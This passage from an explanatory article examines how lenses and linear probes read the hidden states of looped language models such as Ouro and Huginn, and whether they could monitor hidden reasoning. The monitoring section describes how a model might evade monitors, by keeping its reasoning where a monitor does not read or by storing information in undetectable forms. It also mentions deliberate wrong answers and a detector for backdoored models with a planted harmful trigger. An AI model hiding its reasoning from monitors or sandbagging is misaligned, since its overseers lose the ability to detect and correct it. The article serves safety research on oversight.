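For the wider removal, Wang and Reid removed the ten token directions that best reconstructed each state. As a control, they removed the directions of ten random tokens from all the edited loops, which left 37 of 42 answers correct. The control matches the number of directions removed but not how much of the state was removed, because directions chosen to fit a state normally take more out of it than random ones. The ten directions can also stand for ten different words. So the test shows that something in the readable part of loop 2 matters, but we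 can't attribute the effect to one concept.

In Huginn, the timing of an intervention can mislead in a similar way. Removing ten directions just before the output left none of 28 answers correct, but doing so during an earlier stretch of the run left 27 correct. This fits the earlier experiments with the injected input, in which Huginn kept rebuilding its content from the prompt.

### What can a lens miss?

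All four lenses rank single tokens, so they cannot directly show content that takes a sentence to express. A lens can show "Italy", for example, but no single token expresses a decision to answer wrongly on purpose. A monitor would have to infer that decision from words such as "wrong" or "test", which also occur in innocent contexts.

Even a concept that has a name can appear under an unexpected one. In Qwen's states for the riddle about the boot-shaped country, Wang and Reid found the English token for Italy 344 times and the Chinese token 102 times, so searching only for the English token would have missed part of the content. Researchers can't check the translations of a concept they haven't thought to look for.

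A lens reading can also miss content that is spread over many directions. In Ouro, 50 token directions reconstructed only 21.5 per cent of the variance in the states. Some of the remaining variance may be unimportant, since variance does not measure meaning, but the token readings do not show how much of it matters.

The number of words a lens appears to find also depends on how they are counted. Wang and Reid gave Ouro and Huginn lists of words to remember and checked how many were readable in the models' states. Counting by rank, they found an average of 2.4 words in Ouro and 1.8 in Huginn. When they instead rebuilt the states from token directions, as in the search for Italy, the averages rose to 4.9 and 3.6. The lists were the same, so they had missed at least half of the readable words in the first count.

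Wang and Reid write that the Jacobian lens can also miss content that the model holds but that does not affect the next token. Such content has a derivative of zero, so the lens should give it no weight. In (2 * 3) + (4 * 5), the 6 could have no effect on the next token while the model works out the 20, which is when a researcher would want to find it.

That argument is only partly right. The lens applies the same average map to every prompt, whether or not a concept is idle on that prompt. It can therefore still read an idle 6 if the model stores it in the same direction as an active one. The lens loses content in directions that rarely affect the target across the fitting text, and a model might well use such directions for storage.

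Their test of the blind spot is inconclusive. When the prompt asked models to think of an absent concept, the concept was no more readable than comparison words, and the same was true without the request. The models may have held the concept in an unreadable form or not held it at all.

### Reading correctness without words

A probe does not need the output head, so it can detect information that no token in the vocabulary expresses. Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, used linear probes to predict whether Ouro would answer a logic puzzle correctly, before it had stated an answer. Each puzzle lists facts and rules, and the model must decide whether a statement is true, false or unknown. The model, Ouro-RLTT, is a version of Ouro-2.6B-Thinking trained further with reinforcement learning.

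In this experiment, Ouro wrote out its reasoning. Kirin averaged the states across the positions of the prompt and the first 48 tokens of that reasoning, for three layers in each of the four loops. The test kept only answers that had not stated a conclusion within those 48 tokens. The paper first appeared in July 2026, and earlier versions had read the text up to the final-answer line and called the result "strictly pre-answer". A later audit found that 56 per cent of the answers in one set had given the correct conclusion before that line.

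With the stricter cut, the probe scored a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one 76 per cent of the time. Using the probabilities Ouro assigned to its own tokens as the score gave 52 per cent, where guessing gives 50. The test included 412 answers, 45 of them wrong.

The probe might only have been detecting hard questions. On 1,164 new puzzles, Kirin compared it with a baseline that combined the token probabilities with six facts about the question, such as its length and the number of steps in the proof. The baseline and the probe both scored 68 per cent. Combining them raised the score to 73 per cent, but the improvement was within the margin of error.

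Comparing a right and a wrong answer to the same question removes difficulty as an explanation. Here the results differed between tests:

| Model and task | Pairs of answers | Correct answer scored higher (per cent) | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro-RLTT, logic puzzles | 73 | 74 | 64 to 83 |
| Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, logic puzzles | 102 | 57 | 46 to 67 |
| Ouro-RLTT, GSM8K | 253 | 53 | 45 to 61 |

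The last two intervals include 50 per cent, so those tests neither show an effect nor rule out a modest one. Even the clear result may have a simple explanation. In most of the 237 pairs in the new set, the wrong answer came earlier in the text than the right one. The probe chose correctly in 76 per cent of those pairs and in 52 per cent of the others, so it may mostly detect that the model is about to answer too soon.

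A separate language model that Kirin trained to read the same 48 tokens of text did about as well as the probe on these pairs, so the information was available in the text. The probe's success is therefore no evidence of reasoning beyond what Ouro had written.

There is also no evidence that Ouro uses the signal. Kirin tried seven ways of choosing a direction to add to the hidden states, and none consistently improved the answers. Those directions came from other probes and training methods, so the experiment did not directly test the early correctness signal. Of the four claims, the probe supports the first and, on the logic puzzles, perhaps the second.

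Another of Kirin's experiments gives more evidence about unreadable states. Probes ranked finished answers by quality, using the state after an early layer in each loop. At layer 8, the probe's top choice was among the best answers 40 per cent of the time in loop 1, 56 per cent in loop 2 and 63 per cent in loop 3, compared with 28 per cent by chance. Probes trained on scrambled labels also beat chance, for unknown reasons, but the real probe's lead over them grew from 6 points in loop 1 to 19 in loop 4.

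The logit lens hardly ever matches Ouro's next token in the middle of a loop, but a simple linear probe found useful information there, in much the same direction from one loop to the next. A probe trained on loop 3 worked on loop 4 with no measurable loss.

### Could lenses monitor hidden reasoning?

An unreadable state therefore doesn't prove that a model has stopped reasoning. Readable words may disappear from the lens output because the state has changed form, or because no single word expresses the information. Huginn's state after R4, which Lu and colleagues could read only through the coda, is an example of the first case.

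A readable state also does not show that a monitor would catch everything. Suppose a model reasons in five hidden steps and a lens has a 70 per cent chance of finding each one, independently of the others. The lens would find at least one step 99.8 per cent of the time, but all five only 17 per cent of the time. One step might be enough to raise an alarm, but the lens could miss the one that reveals the model's purpose. The misses may also not be independent. If the model keeps the whole chain at a position the monitor does not read, the monitor will miss all five steps.

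BlueDot Impact's write-up argues that monitoring latent reasoning "may be tractable" because the coda lens showed Huginn's answers changing from wrong to right. It also suggests that methods for new architectures may follow predictable patterns, because von Busch developed the coda lens before learning that another group had done so. This independent development is modest support, since Huginn's coda is the obvious place to look for a decoder. The write-up calls for causal tests and describes the findings as far too preliminary to show whether monitoring could work in the largest models.

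Barez and colleagues make a better argument for optimism in their survey, pointing out that an alarm can be useful without revealing the mechanism behind what it detects. They cite a 2024 experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues on models with a planted trigger for harmful behaviour. The experiment used a detector based on the difference between the models' states for "yes" and "no" answers to a question about doing something dangerous. It separated triggered from normal behaviour with a score above 99 per cent, on the same scale as Kirin's 76. The first claim may therefore be enough for an alarm. But these were ordinary transformers, and their planted behaviour left an unusually clear trace.

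Barez and colleagues are, on the whole, more sceptical. They worry mainly about false confidence, where a team examines part of a model, finds no deception and concludes that the model is safe, while the deception lies in the part it did not examine. They recommend that researchers report what they examined with every negative result. For Huginn's sums, this would mean reporting that two lenses showed no separate steps at the last prompt position, instead of concluding that the model has no hidden steps.

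They also warn that monitors can fail without any visible error when the inputs differ from those used to develop them, and that legitimate reasoning can look suspicious. A sufficiently capable model might learn to store information in forms that a known monitor does not detect. They therefore recommend combining internal monitoring with tests of the model's behaviour, since each can catch problems the other misses.
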